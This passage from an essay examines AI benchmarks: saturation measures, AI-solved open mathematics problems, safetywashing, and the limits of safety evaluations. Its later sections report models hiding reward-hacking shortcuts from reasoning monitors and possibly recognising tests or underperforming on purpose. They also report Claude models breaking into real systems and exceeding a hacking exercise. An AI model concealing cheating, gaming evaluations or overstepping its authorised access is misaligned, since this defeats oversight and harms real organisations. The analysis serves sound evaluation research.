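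This would work less well against memorised answers, since a model that already knows a particular fix will still know it after the extra training. It would do nothing about bad tests. Every company would also have to let an outsider train its model or do the training itself under agreed rules, and companies that sell access to their best models rarely share the weights. The results may also be less relevant to a business that wants to use a model as sold, since it may not care whether the model's skill at fixing bugs comes from practice, provided the skill carries over to its own code.

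### Saturation

SWE-bench Verified had also stopped separating the best models from one another. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the differences between the top models are too small to be statistically reliable and their scores are close to the highest that seems achievable. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated.

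They measure this with an index based on the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅. They divide the gap by its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance with a different sample of questions:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m )

index = exp(−R²)

Here m is the effective number of test items. An index near 1 means that noise could easily explain the gap, while an index near 0 means that the gap is large compared with the noise. By default, Akhtar and colleagues set m to √n instead of the expected n, the size of the test set. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest ones would hardly ever count as saturated.

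This choice makes a large difference. Suppose that the best model on a 500-item benchmark scores 80.9% and the fifth-best scores 78%.

| | Default (m ≈ 22) | All items count (m = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 12.1 points | 2.6 points |
| R | 0.24 | 1.14 |
| Index | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| Category | Very high saturation | Low saturation |

There is a case for discounting large test sets, since faulty questions and differences in setup add errors that don't shrink as the test grows. But the square root of the number of tasks doesn't estimate those errors, and treating 500 tasks as 22 is a drastic discount.

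Akhtar and colleagues found that, by their default measure, 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. When they counted all items instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, though the benchmarks' order changed little. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is therefore much less secure than the claim that some are more saturated than others.

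Saturation was more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those released in the past two years, but the trend in the index was not statistically significant on its own. Age and test-set size did stand out when the researchers considered all the factors together. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and so a lower index.

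Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test questions private does not prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a sizeable benefit. Even when secrecy keeps answers out of the training data, it can't stop models from saturating a benchmark by becoming good at the task.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is a valid test of some ability and the top models all score close to the maximum, they may simply have mastered it, in which case saturation is good news. The index can be the same whether the models have mastered the benchmark or bad tests have created a ceiling. It also leaves out the second half of the definition, closeness to the maximum possible score, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models that all score about 20% would also get an index close to 1. Engineers had to read the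 tasks to find out why SWE-bench Verified had levelled off.

### Unsolved mathematics as a test

Unsolved problems avoid some of these difficulties. If nobody knows the answer, it can't be in the training data, and there are always harder problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. Hundreds of papers followed on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that these papers cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems given to the model, 63% of them fully solved. They also report that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

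Lean's proof checker is a much stricter test than the ones in SWE-bench. It rejects incomplete arguments and accepts any valid proof, whatever its style. Someone still has to translate the problem into Lean correctly, and a success rate depends on who chose the problems. The 372 results are about 9% of the problems attempted, whereas OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, according to Leech and colleagues. Neither figure means much to a reader who doesn't know how hard the problems were.

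In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, raise a different objection. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using these problems as a benchmark. They write that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods", which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of hastily announced true-or-false verdicts could leave this discussion and simplification undone.

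This is close to Goodhart's law, although the declaration doesn't mention it. Proofs went together with human understanding because people had to understand a great deal to find them. That link weakens once a machine can find proofs. The proxy then fails as a measure of human understanding, but a proof of an open problem is still about the best evidence there can be of what AI can do.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics is in crisis, but says that mathematicians have different aims. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, seek understanding largely in order to solve problems. For the second group, a solved problem is much closer to being the goal than a proxy for it.

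*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), published on the website Proofs and Prompts, adds two further replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time, because ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before, for instance with computer-assisted proofs. If celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines, he considers that a discovery in itself. The mathematician Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most, but notes that universities have long judged people by their publication lists. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. On this view, mathematics had a problem with its metrics well before AI companies arrived, much like the British universities Strathern wrote about.

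OpenAI's response to the declaration led to AGMAI, an independent advisory group of nine mathematicians. Martin Hairer, a member who had also signed the declaration, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that members are unpaid and free to say what they like in public. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) gives advice on how to publish results, but first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

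OpenAI drew on the advice about publishing but did not agree to stop. In its 6 October announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI called it "important to continue to evaluate our internal frontier models on mathematics" and promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding the major results. Its next release, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, was published on 26 October and came somewhat closer to the medallists' position. In it, OpenAI described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said that it had asked outside experts to organise groups of researchers to make sense of them.

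## Safety benchmarks: whether better scores mean safer models

A machine-checked proof is good evidence of what a model can do, but to show that a model is safe, a company also has to measure how the model tends to behave. Researchers have built benchmarks for honesty, bias and resistance to misuse, among other things. A good score is reassuring only if a more dangerous model would have scored worse, and there are several reasons why it might not.

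### Whether safety scores measure anything besides capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything that capability benchmarks miss. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense and mathematics. Strong models tended to do well on all of them, so one number could summarise most of the differences. They calculated this number with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. The sum captured 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

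The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and a negative one means more capable models tended to look less safe. The researchers called anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. In every row of this table, a higher score is meant to indicate a safer model.

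| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat a model's restrictions | −31.4% |
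| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capability. A company could therefore improve its score by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They accuse Google DeepMind of something similar for reporting results on a set of bias questions that the benchmark's designers had included only as a comparison for a harder set. Scores on the comparison questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

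Sometimes the scoring formula creates the problem. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Model A gets 60% of questions right and always states 60% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. Model B gets 95% right but always states 85%. A's Brier score is 0.24 and B's is 0.0575, so B scores far better even though its confidence is ten points too low. This happens because the Brier score adds to the calibration error a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Among the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 20.1%.

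Some of the low correlations are less certain than they appear in the table. If the 26 models were independent, a measured correlation of 28.5% would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −13% to 61%, which spans the 40% line. Models from the same company are not really independent, so the true range is wider. The high correlations are more certain, since even the lower end of the range for ETHICS is above 60%.

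A high correlation also doesn't show what causes it. Companies with large budgets may train more capable models and also spend more on safety training, so capability and safety scores would rise together even if safety training caused the rise in safety scores. Ren and colleagues' results for base models, which have not yet been trained into chat models, provide a partial check. TruthfulQA scores still correlated with capability at 69.7% in those models, so safety training can't be the main explanation there.

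Greater capability can itself make a model safer. A model that knows more medicine will give fewer patients a dangerous dose by mistake, and this is a safety gain even if the model is also better at mathematics. If a benchmark measures a real safety property and its scores rise with capability, Ren and colleagues expect that property to improve without special effort, and they advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist in larger models. But they deny that overall risk must fall, because more capable models also have more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A high TruthfulQA score may therefore be accurate without being evidence that the model's developer did any safety work.

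Researchers could find such evidence by comparing models of equal capability, or the same model before and after safety training. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep making these comparisons once a benchmark became popular. In image recognition, early work on robustness to corrupted pictures used measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later work gradually abandoned them. Ren and colleagues would rather build the control for capability into the benchmark, as the pure measure of calibration error does. They also recommend recalculating the correlations whenever training methods change. The strongest models in their study date from early 2024, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest.

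### What happens when developers train on a safety measure

The ranking of models on ImageNet stayed largely reliable through years of competition. One reason may be that researchers used the test set only to choose between models, which puts fairly weak pressure on a measure. Training on the measure itself puts much stronger pressure on it, because each update pushes the model directly towards a better score. Thomas and Uminsky's argument about cost functions applies best to this kind of training.

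Google did this by accident with a measure that matters for safety. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a weakness in the grading.

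Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features that suggest cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

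If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts then rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who relied on counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was cheating more.

This was a single small run, and Google did not use it for any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. In a similar run that hid the reasoning from the grading process, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change. Google uses the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

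Google could see the problem because it had a second measure, the features of the solutions. This example supports Thomas and Uminsky's slate of metrics better than most of their own cases do, though the slate would have been less useful if Google had trained on both measures. A safety test kept out of training works much like a test set.

Outsiders rarely know which measures a company has kept out of training. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, write that a model could game a test by learning to say it might be wrong while its confidence remains badly calibrated, or by refusing a harmful request but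 complying after a slight rewording. They recommend tests that generate new scenarios and vary the wording, but offer no data on how well this works.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is legitimate, and the training has worked if the model also refuses versions of those requests that its developers never thought of.

### Whether models behave in use as they do in tests

A test may mislead if the model recognises it as a test, even if no model has been trained on it. OpenAI distinguishes this recognition from the broader habit of reasoning about oversight and feedback, and warns that such reasoning may not remain readable in a model's written output. Counting how often a model mentions being tested may therefore underestimate how often it recognises a test.

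If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent test runs, one can be about 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour in such situations is below 0.3%. But if it recognised 900 of the runs as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves in ordinary use, only the other 100 are evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to about 3%. If it recognised all of them, a perfect score would be almost no evidence of how it behaves in use. The 3% limit assumes that the unrecognised runs resemble ordinary use, which they may not.

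METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and reviews companies' risk assessments, raised this problem in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was that the model might have recognised tests, weakening the company's alignment assessment. It also pointed to misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

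A model that believes it is being tested does not necessarily behave better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. A model that believes this may attack a system it would otherwise leave alone, so the test could exaggerate the danger. But a cautious model should notice signs that its targets are real.

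Anthropic itself has found it hard to settle on an interpretation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes in its list of criticisms a letter in which the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from that statement.

Another case is harder to blame on a faulty setup. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%), in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Anthropic had turned off the hacking safeguards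 it applies to its general-release models, so the figure does not describe what ordinary customers would see.

Newer models misbehaved less often in the test, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the newer models were more aware of being evaluated. The lower rate fits both explanations, but only better training would give users much reason to expect the improvement to continue outside the test.

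### How test results enter decisions

These doubts matter in practice because companies use tests to decide which precautions a model needs. Google bases its Frontier Safety Framework on "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model's abilities could create severe risks. The company assesses its models against such levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

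When a company adds safeguards once a model's score reaches a threshold, errors in the test can lead to too many safeguards or too few. A model that has seen the answers to a test of weapons knowledge may look more dangerous than it is, and the company may add safeguards it does not need. Broken questions can make a model look less dangerous than it is. If flawed tasks capped scores on a test of hacking ability at about 84%, as they appeared to on SWE-bench Verified, and the threshold were 85%, a model could solve every sound task without triggering the safeguards.

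The incentives also differ. On a public leaderboard, a company benefits from a high score, so it has every reason to seek its model's best performance. On a test for dangerous capabilities, a low score lets the company release the model sooner and with fewer restrictions, so it may have less reason to look for prompts or tools that would raise the score. A model could also underperform on purpose. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon considers this possibility, and the possibility that the model recognizes when it is being tested, in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

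Saturation is another problem, because a test that models have mastered can no longer show that they lack an ability. This has already affected assessments of whether AI could automate AI research, which might speed up development beyond what people can control. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic still rated this risk as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

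When tests can no longer settle whether a model is safe, the assessment depends more on judgement, and assessors can disagree. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive access to unpublished data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which would mean that a company can judge the current risk correctly and still miss an early warning.

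In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had reached a similarly mixed verdict on whether the models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

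A safety conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities becomes weaker as models become more capable, even if alignment scores stay the same. It also depends on tests that can show what a model is unable to do, and those tests become less useful as scores approach the maximum.

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

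Cotra argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can check their judgement and rival companies can try the same methods. She accepts that companies will insist on some redactions. She also thinks talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature, because most of the claims companies now make are too vague to confirm or refute.
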